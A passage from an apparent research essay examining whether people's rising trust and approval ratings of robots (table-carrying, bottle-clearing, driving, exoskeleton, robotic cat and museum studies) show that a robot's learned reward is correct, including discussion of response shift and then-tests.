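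People who trusted the robot more at the start were more likely to switch in the first part, and people who were more confident in themselves were less likely to. If the published coefficients are per point on the scale, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.6, and each extra point of confidence divided them by about 5. Together, the two ratings correctly predicted in 74% of cases whether a person would switch.

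About 20 people switched strategy in the first part. Their trust was already high and stayed at roughly the same level. This is the best evidence in the series that people can change strategy at a robot's prompting and keep trusting it. It is also evidence that their trust didn't come from what the robot did, though someone who saw only the final ratings might have thought it did.

Trust rose significantly among the 23 or so participants who kept their own strategy. Nikolaidis and colleagues explain the rise by noting that these participants had just seen the robot adapt to them. But their first ratings were lower, which left more room to rise, and low first ratings tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. The experiment had no comparison with a robot that didn't adapt, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the robot's adaptation.

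This extra trust did not make people more willing to switch in the second part, although the researchers had expected it to. Only 13% of those who had held out, about three people, changed their strategy, and everyone who had already switched stayed with the robot's way. Overall, 47% followed the robot's goal in the first part and 53% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who had held out had also become more confident in their ability to do the task. They had finished it their own way once and had good reason to expect the same moves to work again.

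So trust grew most among the people who changed their behaviour least. If Ana's robot let her put the mugs back on the high shelf whenever she insisted, her ratings might rise for the same reason. We could infer from the higher ratings that the robot gives in, but not that it had learned where the mugs go.

### Does switching once make people switch again?

In the hallway experiment described in the last section, most participants who had kept their own strategy in the table task did so again, compared with half of those who had switched.

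Nikolaidis and colleagues also gave the hallway task to 65 people who had not done the table task first, and 48% of them switched sides. People who had already switched in the table task were about as likely to switch in the hallway (50%), but those who had seen the robot give way were much less likely to (21%). If adaptability were a fixed trait, sorting people by their behaviour in the first task should have produced one group well above 48% and another well below it. There was a group well below 48% but none well above it, which fits people's comments that they expected the robot to yield again. The comparison is between separate samples, so it is only suggestive.

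People who behaved the same way gave different reasons. Among those who switched in both tasks, 47% attributed this to the robot's actions. Among those who switched over the table but then didn't in the hallway, 29% gave the keep-right rule as their reason. Switching over the table hadn't made this second group generally willing to go along with the robot, and their choice seems to have been specific to that task.

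This limits what trust in one task can show about another. Someone might accept the robot's way of turning a table and continue to trust it, then refuse its next suggestion because it conflicts with something they care about.

### Clearing bottles with a real arm

The table and hallway tasks took place on a screen. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested a real robot arm with 51 people from the local community. Each person steered the arm with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. After two practice sessions, they said which bottle they wanted the arm to pick up first, and the researchers set the other bottle as the robot's goal.

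The researchers called whichever bottle the participant hadn't chosen "optimal". This was meant to imitate a case in which one bottle is heavier or harder to grasp, but the two bottles stood in symmetrical positions and the label didn't reflect any such difference. In the robot's planner, the "optimal" bottle was worth 11 points and the participant's choice 10, with a small penalty while the robot and the person disagreed. The researchers used the same 11 and 10 to score team performance, so their finding that mutual adaptation improved performance means that more people switched to the bottle they hadn't originally chosen.

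The experiment again compared three versions of the robot. The first always went to its own bottle, whatever the person did with the joystick. The second used mutual adaptation, and the third used one-way adaptation and helped people reach the bottle they wanted. Each person did the task three times with the same version and then filled in a questionnaire.

With mutual adaptation, 12 of the 16 people guided the arm to the robot's bottle in at least one trial, but only 9 did so in the final trial. With one-way adaptation, only 2 of 17 ever changed bottles, so the robot probably caused most of the switching. In interviews afterwards, only one of the people who had switched under mutual adaptation gave a reason unrelated to the robot.

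People trusted the mutual-adaptation robot more than the fixed one (p = 0.010) and thought they had collaborated with it better (p = 0.017). Its average trust score was 3.94 out of 5. The one-way robot scored highest, but not significantly higher than the mutual-adaptation robot.

That last result doesn't show that people trusted the two robots equally. The average of 3.94 has a standard error of 0.18. If ratings of the one-way robot were about as spread out, the difference between the averages would be uncertain by roughly half a point in either direction. The table experiment included a test designed to rule out a gap of that size, but the researchers report no such test for the bottle task. In their 2017 summary of the series, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the trust ratings as comparable. That is a reasonable description of the averages, but it is stronger than the statistics for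 the bottle task can support.

The comparison with the fixed robot has a different problem. The researchers told people in the mutual and one-way groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report warning people with the fixed robot, which ignored inputs most, so some of its low trust score may have come from surprise. A person who pushes a joystick left and sees the arm go right may think the arm is broken if no one has warned them.

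Two experiments with different tasks and participants both found that people trusted a robot less when it never gave way. A robot can get everyone to its goal by leaving them no alternative, but then their behaviour doesn't show whether they approve.

### Asking people to switch

In these studies the robot influenced people only through its movements. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used the online table task again with 151 people and let some of the robots speak. One version could give a command, and another could make a claim about what it knew, which the researchers hoped would make people more willing to switch.

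| Robot | What it could say | People who switched | Trust, compared with the silent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | 60% | |
| Command | "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% | Equivalent, within half a point |
| Claim | "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% | Equivalence not shown |

The command robot got significantly more people to switch than either of the others. The gap between the claim robot and the silent one could have been chance. The command robot's words don't explain all of its success, because people who switched after a single disagreement never heard it speak. But in earlier data the researchers collected to set up the planner, most people switched as soon as the robot gave a command.

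Everyone with the command robot gave up their stated preference, compared with 60% of those with the silent robot, but average trust in the two robots was about the same. Equivalence tests, which check that a difference is small in both directions, supported this similarity in trust. The result is stronger evidence than the first table experiment offers, because nobody in the command group got their own way, so satisfied holdouts could not have raised that group's average.

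The test failed to show that trust in the claim robot was equivalent, which could mean that trust fell or that the data were too noisy to tell. The researchers' conclusion that the robot "did not retain human trust" is therefore stronger than their test supports.

People's comments suggest that the claim annoyed some of them. One wrote that the robot "felt like he knew better than humans". The researchers wondered whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure, so they tried "I know the best way of doing the task" in a follow-up with 52 users. This time 90% switched, which wasn't significantly more than the earlier 79%, and trust was about the same. One person commented that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it."

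Participants in both studies never saw the robot fail to find the door, so they could not check whether it was right. The robot also didn't mention its sensor, which was the actual reason for facing the door. The researchers suggest that a specific reason might have worked better than a general claim to know best. Some people who heard the command guessed at a reason themselves, saying that the robot "wanted to see the doorway" or that "it was easier for me to move than for him." These people may have changed their beliefs about the task while keeping the same underlying aim of getting the table out of the room.

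### What the trust ratings can support

The 2017 studies make it hard to treat high trust as a sign that a robot shares a person's goal. The clearest case is the command robot, which pushed for the opposite of what people had chosen. Everyone complied, and they trusted it about as much as a robot that had given way to many of its partners.

How far this extends to a home depends on how much people cared about their original strategy, and most of them probably cared very little. In the table task, the researchers had nudged participants towards their "preference" with a remark about the starting angle. The first study paid 50 cents, and nothing in the person's life depended on which way the table faced. In the bottle task, people chose between two bottles in mirror-image positions. Everyone in the command group switched after just a blocked move or a polite request, which also suggests weak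 preferences. Ana reaches for her mugs every morning, so she might mind more if a robot persuaded her to stop using the high shelf.

Exposure was also short. People completed two or three runs in the first table study and three in the bottle study. That is long enough to change a strategy, but it leaves little time for irritation to build up or for someone to get used to a result they disliked at first. *Mechanical Turk* workers watching videos may also react differently from people standing next to a machine. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) similarly notes that much of the wider research on trust has used scripted behaviour, simulations or robots secretly controlled by a person.

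"HERB is trustworthy" is a statement about the robot's character or reliability, so a person could agree with it and still think that the table ended up the wrong way round. None of the studies asked people at the end which way they would choose if they were working alone, so none can show whether people who switched strategy also changed their preference.

A robot with a wrong learned reward could resemble either kind of robot in these experiments. If it always puts Ana's mugs on the low shelf, even after she moves them, it is like the fixed robot, and the 2017 results suggest that she would trust it less. If it would switch shelves after she moved them a few times, it is like the mutual-adaptation robot, and she might rate it highly whether she held out or gave up. Her trust would then depend more on how the robot handled the disagreement than on where it first put the mugs.

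### When yielding costs the person something

Later studies have turned to repeated encounters in which the person has a reason to resist. They do not replicate the 2017 experiments, because the tasks, robots and measures are all different.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people share a simulated road with an autonomous car that tried to make them slow down. Drivers earned points for moving forward, so they earned fewer by yielding. The study used 36 encounters, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose whether to yield or pass, and 10 people in a laboratory drove with a steering wheel and pedals.

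The car used a standard method that predicts how a driver will respond and assumes that the response won't change. The method worked at first. By the end, online participants passed the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The laboratory drivers got further along the road in all three settings. They had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so they were probably responding to the car and not just becoming better drivers.

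In the 2017 table task, everyone who had switched kept doing it the robot's way for two more trials. But the table moved only if both partners agreed, and people lost nothing by going along with the robot. The drivers, by contrast, could get past the car without its cooperation and gained points when they did. A change in strategy may therefore last only until the person finds a better response, and approval measured soon after the change may not last either.

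Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that were harder to predict. In one study, 11 people repeatedly crossed a room in the path of a drone. A drone that varied how early it backed off got people to yield more consistently than one that always backed off at the same distance. In another, 20 people drove alongside a car that planned for how drivers would adapt over 30 encounters in each setting. It kept its influence better than the standard car, but people found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. The driving survey had no question about whether they trusted it.

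Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, did ask. Thirty people drove a simulated car while an autonomous car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. One was predictable and accommodating. Another was deliberately unpredictable and leaned towards asserting itself. The third switched between these two styles, becoming assertive when too few of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. People gave these median ratings on a seven-point scale:

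| Controller | Comfort | Tension or unease | Trust that it would behave safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Switching | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Assertive | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Drivers increasingly took advantage of the accommodating car and got further along the road as the encounters went on. The switching and assertive controllers both held them back more. The switching controller changed people's behaviour, but most of them didn't trust it much. Mun and colleagues correctly emphasise that people trusted it significantly more than the assertive controller, but its median trust rating of 3 is still below the middle of the scale.

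This seems to conflict with the 2017 studies, where a robot that mixed insisting with giving way scored nearly 4 out of 5. Several differences could explain it. The table and bottle tasks gave people and the robot a shared goal, while the merging car and the driver were competing for the same piece of road. The car also kept its influence by being hard to predict, which is an obvious reason to worry about safety. Finally, each driver tried all three controllers and could compare a pushy car with a polite one, whereas each person in the 2017 studies met only one kind of robot.

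## Does approval rise with exposure when the robot stays the same?

Unlike the robots in the last section, Ana's robot isn't trying to change what people do. It puts the mugs on the low shelf in the same way every evening, so if her rating rises over five weeks, something about Ana or her kitchen must have changed.

That rise is easier to interpret if we know whether practice raises approval of bad robots as much as approval of good ones. Suppose people try two robots, one that suits them and one that doesn't. Practice might raise both ratings by about the same amount through general adjustment, as people get used to the noise or the controls of either robot. Or it might widen the gap, because people need time to notice which robot is helping. A high rating after weeks of use is weaker evidence than it looks that a robot suits its user if both ratings rise by similar amounts, but stronger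 evidence if the gap widens.

### Walking at a machine's pace

In *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization*, Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2025) tested ten people walking on a treadmill in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that straps to the body. The exoskeleton moved their hips, knees and pelvis. The researchers deliberately made the motors stiff and asked people to stay passive.

Each person tried three gaits for two minutes each. The personalised gait came from a statistical model that used walking speed, height, weight, age and gender to predict how the person would walk. The standard gait was an average of recordings from 42 other people, and the random gait was a recording of just one of them. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell people how the gaits differed. After each gait, people rated it on seven-point scales. The analysis treated each rating as a sum:

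rating = effect of the gait + effect of its position (first, second or third) + the person's own baseline

Overall comfort, naturalness and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the gaits. But people rated whichever gait came third well above whichever came first:

| Rating | Third gait compared with first | p |
|---|---|---|
| Overall comfort | +1.43 | 0.01 |
| Naturalness | +1.35 | 0.013 |
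| Similarity to the person's own walking | +1.85 | 0.002 |

Position had no significant effect on enjoyment, so people became more comfortable without clearly having more fun.

The result for similarity is the most worrying one for anyone who uses ratings to check a learned reward. To rate similarity, people compare the machine's behaviour with a fact about themselves, much as they do when they rate "The robot did what I wanted". Because the order varied, there is no reason to think that the third gaits were closer to people's own walking than the first ones, yet people rated them almost two points more similar. If six minutes of walking can change ratings this way, five weeks with a kitchen robot might well affect Ana's answer about whether it does what she wants.

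The study is a much weaker test of whether personalisation matters. Luciani and colleagues checked their model against the 42 people in the recordings, predicting each person's gait from the others' data. The typical error in the hip's forward and backward swing was 7.6 degrees for the personalised gait and 7.0 for the standard one. At the knee, the error was 5.8 degrees for the personalised gait and 6.4 for the standard one. The personalised gait was therefore no more accurate overall, so people had little reason to prefer it.

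The random gait should have been easier to tell apart from the standard gait. Sensors at the knees recorded average forces about 45% higher on the right and 60% higher on the left, so the machine and the person were pushing against each other harder. People still didn't rate the random gait significantly lower, but with only ten participants, a real difference could easily have been missed. The effect of position on comfort has a standard error of about half a point. If comparisons between gaits were equally imprecise, a difference of less than about one point would probably have gone undetected.

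The participants were healthy and aged 23 to 27, and someone who can't walk without an exoskeleton might judge it differently. Nobody walked in the same gait three times, so they probably got used to the exoskeleton in general, including its uncomfortable ankle cuffs and sideways sway. The forces at the knees did not fall significantly from the first gait to the third, so people may have stopped minding the machine before they learned to move with it.

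### How much practice can change

Eight minutes, including a short warm-up, is very little practice. *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (Poggensee and Collins, 2021) describes a study in which 15 people each walked for about nine hours over several days. Their exoskeletons pushed at the ankles to make walking easier, and none of the participants had worn one before. The researchers estimated energy use from people's breathing and compared it with energy use in the same device when it gave no push.

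They wanted to separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of a setting chosen for the individual. On the first day, everyone tried a generic pattern of assistance, based on the settings that had worked best for ten people in a pilot study. On later days people trained in three groups of five, which the researchers had drawn at random before the first test:

- The static group trained only with the generic pattern. They heard a sound every two minutes, as the other groups did when their pattern changed, so they didn't know that theirs stayed the same.
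- The continued-optimisation group trained with an algorithm that tried different patterns, measured the person's energy use and gradually settled on the best ones. Each day it carried on from where it had stopped.
- The re-optimisation group had the same algorithm, but it started again every day, so the patterns kept varying widely.

All three groups went back to the generic pattern for regular tests. That pattern never changed, so any improvement in these tests had to come from the person. Comparing the generic pattern with a customised one in the same people after training then showed how much customisation helped.

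On the first day, the generic pattern reduced energy use by 10% on average. After training, the continued-optimisation group used 31% less energy with the generic pattern and 39% less with their customised patterns. Practice therefore provided about half of the final saving and customisation about a quarter. The remaining quarter was present from the start. People needed about 109 minutes of assisted walking to get close to their best performance with the generic pattern.

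These shares are rough. The 10% is an average over all 15 people, while the other two figures come from five. The static group ended at 28%, but its improvement over the first day wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because some of its members did well from the start. The customised patterns also pushed harder than the generic one and slightly later in the stride. The timing of their peak push varied little between people, so some of the benefit credited to customisation may have come from a pattern that would suit most trained walkers.

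The re-optimisation group walked for as long as the continued-optimisation group but saved only 17.5% with the generic pattern, not significantly more than on the first day. With five people in a group, this could be chance, but it fits the idea that people need practice with fairly steady behaviour, not just time in the machine. A household robot that does the same thing every evening would give its owner plenty of such practice.

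In *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* (2019), Panizzolo, Freisinger and colleagues found a smaller effect that came sooner. The exosuit's cables pulled on the backs of the thighs to help the hips extend. Eight male cadets from the United States Military Academy wore it in five sessions within 20 days while carrying a 20.4 kg load. In each session, they walked for 20 minutes with the power on and then five minutes with it off.

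The powered suit cut energy use by 6.2% in the first session and 10.3% in the fifth, and the saving reached its final level by the third. The suit's peak force stayed at about 300 newtons, so the cadets had become better at using it. Five of them returned after five months without the suit. Their average saving was 10.1%, not significantly different from the 11.1% in their last training session. If other kinds of adaptation last as well as this, taking Ana's robot away for a few weeks would not erase her adaptation to it.

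### Why energy savings are not approval

The two training studies show that people can benefit much more from a machine that hasn't changed, but we can't tell from this whether they liked it more. A person can use less energy in an exoskeleton and still dislike wearing it, or enjoy a device that saves them no energy.

Panizzolo and colleagues asked the cadets to rate how hard the walking felt, from 6 (no exertion) to 20 (maximal exertion). The average rating at the end of the powered walk was 11.5 in the first session and 11.3 in the fifth, a change well within chance, although the energy saving had grown by about two-thirds. Perceived exertion also didn't correlate with the size of the saving. Feeling less effort is closer to approving of a device than using less oxygen is, though it isn't the same thing, and perceived exertion didn't follow the improvement in skill.

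In every session, the cadets said that walking felt harder once the power was off. They may have noticed the help, but the unpowered walk always came last and their effort ratings had already risen during the powered part, so some of the difference may have been tiredness.

Poggensee and Collins didn't measure preferences. They remark that many participants disliked the assistance at first but had a higher opinion of it by the end. We would expect this if practice raises approval, but it is only an impression. Their static group would have been ideal for collecting ratings. Its members spent hours with one unchanging pattern without knowing it was unchanging, so a rise in their ratings could not have come from a better setting.

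Some evidence suggests that the setting people prefer also changes with experience. Luciani and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ingraham, Remy and Rouse as evidence that people new to exoskeletons prefer lower levels of assistance. Poggensee and Collins's participants said at first that the generic pattern seemed too strong, but were more comfortable with it later. In the continued-optimisation group, the algorithm was still increasing the strength of the pushes when the experiment ended, but it set the pushes to save energy, so the increase doesn't show what people liked.

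If preferred settings do move this way, approval could rise because the robot's behaviour has become right for the person. Someone who wants to walk comfortably may need a gentle push on the first day and a strong one on the sixth, even though their goal hasn't changed. Ana might find her robot arm's speed alarming in the first week and convenient in the fifth, once she knows when to keep her hands out of its way. A higher rating for its speed would then be justified, even though the arm was too fast for her when she first rated it.

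### When equal exposure has unequal effects

Two online experiments gave people equal exposure to better and worse robots. Approval did not rise for every robot, as it would have if people were adjusting to robots in general.

In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) showed 315 people over 65 clips of a robotic cat meant for older adults living alone. The cat communicated with meows and purrs, coloured lights on its collar and icons on a small screen. To remind its owner to take medicine, for example, it meowed three times and flashed a red light while the screen showed pills. One group saw and heard all the signals, another got no icons, and a third got no sounds.

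People went through nine situations and judged what the cat was trying to communicate. They then repeated all nine without having learned which answers were right. After each round they rated the cat from 0 to 10 on several questions. Chi and colleagues defined acceptance as the average of how much people liked the cat and how excited they would be to have it around.

| Group | Acceptance, first round | Acceptance, second round | Ease of understanding, first round | Ease of understanding, second round |
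|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| No icons | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Both groups saw the cat for the same number of rounds, but acceptance rose only in the group with icons, which could readily work out what the cat meant. This suggests that repetition helped by giving people a chance to understand the cat. If familiarity alone had raised acceptance, acceptance should have risen in the group without icons too.

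The evidence for this is only moderate. The two groups differed significantly in acceptance after the second round (p = 0.028) but not after the first, which doesn't show that their acceptance changed by different amounts. Chi and colleagues do not report a direct test comparing the two changes. The changes were also small, and the median participant finished the study in under 25 minutes without meeting the cat. People who lived with it might grow fond of it even without the icons, or get tired of the meowing.

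In Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, each person tried all the robots, which makes it easier to see whether people learned to tell them apart. The 196 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, moved a cartoon figure around a screen to complete small tasks together with a virtual robot. Some tasks needed only one of them and others needed both at once. There were three robots, which people could tell apart by colour:

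- The fixed robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when the plan stopped working.
- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a task.
- The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still moving, based on where they were heading.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's next goal directly. For the others, it inferred the goal from the person's movement and was wrong about 27% of the time. Both versions finished the tasks faster than the reactive robot, which was faster than the fixed one, but each difference was only about half a second.

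People completed 45 rounds, with equal time on each robot. After every nine rounds, they chose the robot they liked working with most. They favoured the predictive robot from early on, and this preference grew over the rounds. If the published coefficients are per round, the odds of choosing the predictive robot rose by about two-thirds between the first choice and the last.

Familiarity can't easily explain this, because people had practised equally with all three robots. Most likely, they gradually noticed which robot was most useful. A small bonus for finishing quickly gave them an incentive to notice.

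A forced choice can't detect general adjustment, however. The choices could have looked the same if people had come to like all three robots more, or had grown bored with all of them. Liu and colleagues also asked for seven-point ratings, and both predictive robots scored well above the other two. But they collected those ratings only at the end, so they can't show whether approval went up. Ana, by contrast, rates a single robot, so her ratings can rise or fall, but they don't show whether she would like a different robot better.

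### Finding out what a robot is good for

With longer use, people may approve more of one thing a robot does without approving more of the robot as a whole. In the museum study mentioned earlier, *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, six blind participants held the handle of a suitcase-shaped robot that guided them around obstacles. When people blocked the way, participants could either ask them to move or press a button that made the robot say "Excuse me, please move."

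Over three weekly sessions, participants agreed more strongly that it was better for the robot to do the asking (p = 0.0016). Three relied on the robot for most of these requests from the start. The other three began by mostly or always speaking for themselves. One of them went from using the robot for 20% of requests to using it for all of them, and another went from none to 55%. The third, a 21-year-old man who valued doing things for himself, went from none to 57% in a noisy second week, then down to 13% in the third.

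Several participants said the robot's voice carried better than their own in a crowd. They could learn this only by trying both, so approval of this function probably rose because they found out what worked. They also learned to read the robot's movements. One woman came to recognise that the robot was looking for a way through when it shuffled slightly backwards and forwards, and she stopped assuming that it needed her help.

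Confidence changed less consistently. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they could confidently decide how to act even in difficult situations. One man went from neutral to strong agreement, the 21-year-old became less confident in the third week, and another participant's rating never changed. The group showed no reliable trend (p = 0.33), though with six participants only a large and consistent trend would be detectable. Ratings of the robot's competence and the discomfort it caused also rose and fell with no clear trend, sometimes because of how crowded the museum was that day.

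The routes and obstacles also changed from week to week, so the robot's job varied even though the robot stayed the same. A loud voice, for example, is more useful on a noisy day. A study of Ana would have the same problem, since her rating might rise in a week when she had no guests and few dishes.

People can also have serious complaints about a robot after practice with it. Weiss and Huber (2016), in *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot*, interviewed five car-assembly workers three weeks after a robot arm had joined their line. The workers put screws into a motor block and the robot tightened them. Each had spent 8 to 21 hours with it. Four of the five said the robot dictated how they worked and how fast, and four wanted it to adapt more. Two called it a helpful tool.

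One worker said the robot slowed him down. Another missed talking to colleagues during the short breaks in the old routine, and said of the robot, "It completely determines my working rhythm." These workers had adapted to the robot, but having to do so was one of their main complaints. Someone watching them work smoothly alongside it could easily have mistaken their adjustment for approval.

Weiss and Huber interviewed each worker only once, so we don't know whether the complaints were growing or fading. But they describe a 2013 questionnaire study by Buchner and colleagues that followed factory workers' experience of robots over time. Their experience of robots without safety fences was rather bad at first and improved, but it never became as good as their experience of fenced robots, which they didn't have to work with directly. Exposure seems to have reduced the workers' objections without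 removing them.

### Adjustment or better judgement?

The gait study is the clearest case of general adjustment, because ratings rose with practice whichever gait people were walking in. The clearest case of better judgement is the goal-inference study, where people increasingly favoured the most useful of three robots they had used equally often. The robotic cat study is probably closer to a case of better judgement, since acceptance rose only where people could make good sense of the signals. In the museum, people seem to have learned when one function was worth using.

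These two kinds of change have opposite effects on how strongly a high rating suggests that the robot has the right reward. In the made-up example from the first section, adjustment reduced the probability that a highly rated robot had the right reward from 80% to about 57%. Suppose instead that five weeks of use made people more critical of wrong rewards, so that the share of people giving a high rating to a robot with a wrong reward fell from 20% to 10%. If 80% of people whose robot had the right reward still rated it highly, the probability that a highly rated robot had the right reward would rise to about 89%.

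The kind of change to expect probably depends on how much people still have to learn. Liu and colleagues' robots differed by fractions of a second, and people needed repeated rounds to notice the pattern. Ana could see on the first evening that her mugs were on the wrong shelf. She won't learn anything new about that mistake from more evenings with the mugs, so if her rating rises, adjustment is the more likely explanation. She may still learn something when the robot first puts away the wine glasses.

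The studies also suggest that people can adjust quickly. In the gait study it took minutes, so a researcher who waits for the novelty to wear off before collecting ratings may be collecting them from people who have already adjusted. But people who rate a robot immediately may not have seen enough to tell a good robot from a bad one. Ana's rating of six in the fifth week doesn't show whether she had adjusted to the robot or had become better able to judge it. To find out, a researcher would need to know how she rated a robot with a different learned reward after the same amount of practice.

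## Has the person learned something, or have their preferences or standards changed?

Even if a researcher could show that Ana had adjusted to her robot, her rating could have risen from three to six for several reasons. She may have learned that the arm tends to drop mugs on the way to the high shelf, she may have come to enjoy having them on the low shelf by the sink, or she may dislike the low shelf as much as ever but now rate more generously.

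### Asking about a different robot

The table-carrying task makes these possibilities easier to separate, because participants didn't know that the robot's sensor can see the door only when the robot faces it. Suppose a woman wants the robot to face away because that takes less turning. On the first trip the robot fails to find the exit and the table hits the door frame, so on the next trip she turns the robot to face the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people who repeat a task to learn this way. They suggested that letting people watch the robot fail might sometimes work better than trying to change their preference during the task.

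The woman may still want what she wanted before. Suppose she gives 2 points to the shorter turn and 5 to getting through the door without a collision. While she thinks the robot can see in every direction, facing away is worth 7 and facing the door is worth 5. Once she knows about the sensor, facing away is worth only 2, so she switches to facing the door.

A researcher can test for this by asking which way she would turn the table with a robot that could see all round. With that robot, facing away is worth 7 again, so she should return to her old choice if her preferences haven't changed. But if she now values having the robot face the door for its own sake, and gives that finish an extra 4 points, it is worth 9 and she should stick with it.

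She may also have switched only because the robot wouldn't move the other way, so the researcher should ask her to assume that it will turn whichever way she likes. Asking about the present robot before mentioning sensors also helps, because a question about all-round vision reveals the fact.

| What happened | Her choice with the present robot | Her choice with a robot that sees all round |
|---|---|---|
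| She gave in to a stubborn robot | Facing away | Facing away |
| She learned about the sensor | Facing the door | Facing away |
| She came to value facing the door | Facing the door | Facing the door |

A new rating standard would change neither answer, because it affects the score she gives and not what she chooses.

The test covers only the facts that the question changes. Someone who would still turn the all-round robot towards the door may have noticed that the table is easier to carry that way. Before calling this a change of preference, a researcher would have to ask for the person's reasons and then vary the facts they mention too. The answers are also guesses about a robot the person has never used. In the bottle-clearing study, Nikolaidis and colleagues asked people who had switched to justify the switch, but people can do that without saying what they would choose with a different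 robot.

What a robot tells people affects what they can learn. The robot in the study by Nikolaidis and colleagues claimed to know the best way. They contrast this with earlier research on cars, where a driver who hears about an obstacle ahead can look up and see it. If the robot explained instead that its forward camera can't see the door, someone who switched for that reason would know what to do with a robot that also has a rear camera, but someone who switched because the robot claimed to know best wouldn't.

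We could likewise ask Ana where she would want her mugs if the arm never dropped anything. If she says the high shelf, she has learned about the arm and her preference hasn't changed.

### Finding out what one likes

If Ana says she would still want her mugs by the sink, her preference may have changed, or she may have learned something about herself. She had never kept her mugs on a low shelf before the robot put them there, and she has now tried it for five weeks.

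*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models people who are still discovering their preferences. The person tries an option, learns from the reward how much they like it, and uses this to choose better next time. The robot sees only the choices, so if it assumes people like whatever they choose, it may mistake an early experiment for a settled preference. Under this model, Ana's old liking for the high shelf could have been a mistaken guess, and the robot would have been right about her by accident.

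The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* draws a similar distinction for much bigger events. An experience can teach someone what it is like and also change their core preferences. Falling in love for the first time may do both. It is hard to tell how much of each has happened to Ana, because we can't go back and give her earlier self the knowledge she has now. It would help if she had spent as long with a robot that used the high shelf. If she is discovering a taste, she should settle on the shelf that suits her better, but if she is forming a habit, she may prefer whichever she used last.

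### When the standard changes

Researchers who study illness have long had trouble with changing standards, because patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report a stable or improving quality of life. In *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) trace the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they said the programme had helped. Howard and colleagues proposed that people's internal standard for dogmatism had changed, so their ratings from before and after the programme weren't comparable.

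Sprangers and Schwartz later gave a broader account, in which the meaning of a self-rating can change in three ways:

- **Recalibration** is a change in the person's internal scale. Someone rates their back pain 5 out of 10, then has the extreme pain of a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. Ana might become more generous after seeing a friend's robot smash a plate.
- **Reprioritisation** is a change in how much each part of the judgement matters. After a car crash that permanently limits their movement, a person may give more weight to relationships and less to physical abilities. Ana might start to care more about a quiet kitchen than about where the mugs go.
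- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. After depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of their mental health. Ana might first read "The robot did what I wanted" as a question about shelves, and later as a question about whether she had to help.

Reprioritisation is hard to classify as a change in either preferences or standards. In the reward function from the first section, the weights w describe how much each feature matters to the person. If Ana now gives more weight to quiet and less to the position of her mugs, her reward function has changed. Her higher rating then accurately reflects how she feels about the robot, whereas recalibration would change only the number she picks.

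Vanier and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which response shift occurs when a change in the score is not fully explained by a change in what the score is meant to measure. Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation are then possible causes of response shift. Whether Ana's new priorities distort her rating depends on what the researcher wants to measure. They badly distort a measure of how well the robot meets the wishes she had when she demonstrated the task, but not a measure of how well it meets her present wishes.

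### Rating the past again

Howard and colleagues also proposed a way to detect a changed standard. In the then-test, people rate their present state at the end as usual, then immediately rate their earlier state again. Both ratings should use the present standard, so the difference between them shows the real change. The difference between their new and original ratings of the earlier state shows recalibration.

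Suppose Ana gave the robot three on the first evening and gives it six now. When the researcher asks her to think back and judge that first evening again, she gives it five. The rise of three points then splits into two parts:

6 − 3 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 3)

One point of the increase is a real improvement in how she feels about the robot, and the other two come from a more generous standard. This breakdown is correct only if she uses the same standard for both of today's ratings and remembers the first evening accurately.

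Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, tested both assumptions with 24 cancer patients. Before radiotherapy, the patients answered seven questions about their quality of life. On their last day of treatment, typically about six weeks later, they answered the questions again and then took the then-test. Each time, they explained their reasoning aloud.

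The researchers found 83 cases in which patients' standards of comparison differed between the two answers from the last day, even though those answers should have relied on the same standards. They found 70 such cases between the answers from before and after treatment. Of the four other parts of patients' reasoning they examined, three also differed more often on the same day than across the six weeks, though sometimes only slightly.

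Memory was also a problem. Only 60 of the 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described the patient's state in a similar way. One 78-year-old man was supposed to judge the week before his first interview, but described his life before he had cancer. For another question, he repeated the score he had just given for the present. The study was small and relied on the researchers' coding of interviews, but it directly examined whether patients reason in the way the then-test requires.

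Recall errors can also be systematic. People often reconstruct the past from how they feel now and how much they think they should have changed. In an example from Vanier and colleagues, someone who wrongly expects to have gained a skill remembers having been worse at it than they were. If Ana believes that everyone gets used to gadgets, she may remember the first evening as more annoying than it was. Her then-test rating might be three instead of five, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that her standard hadn't changed.

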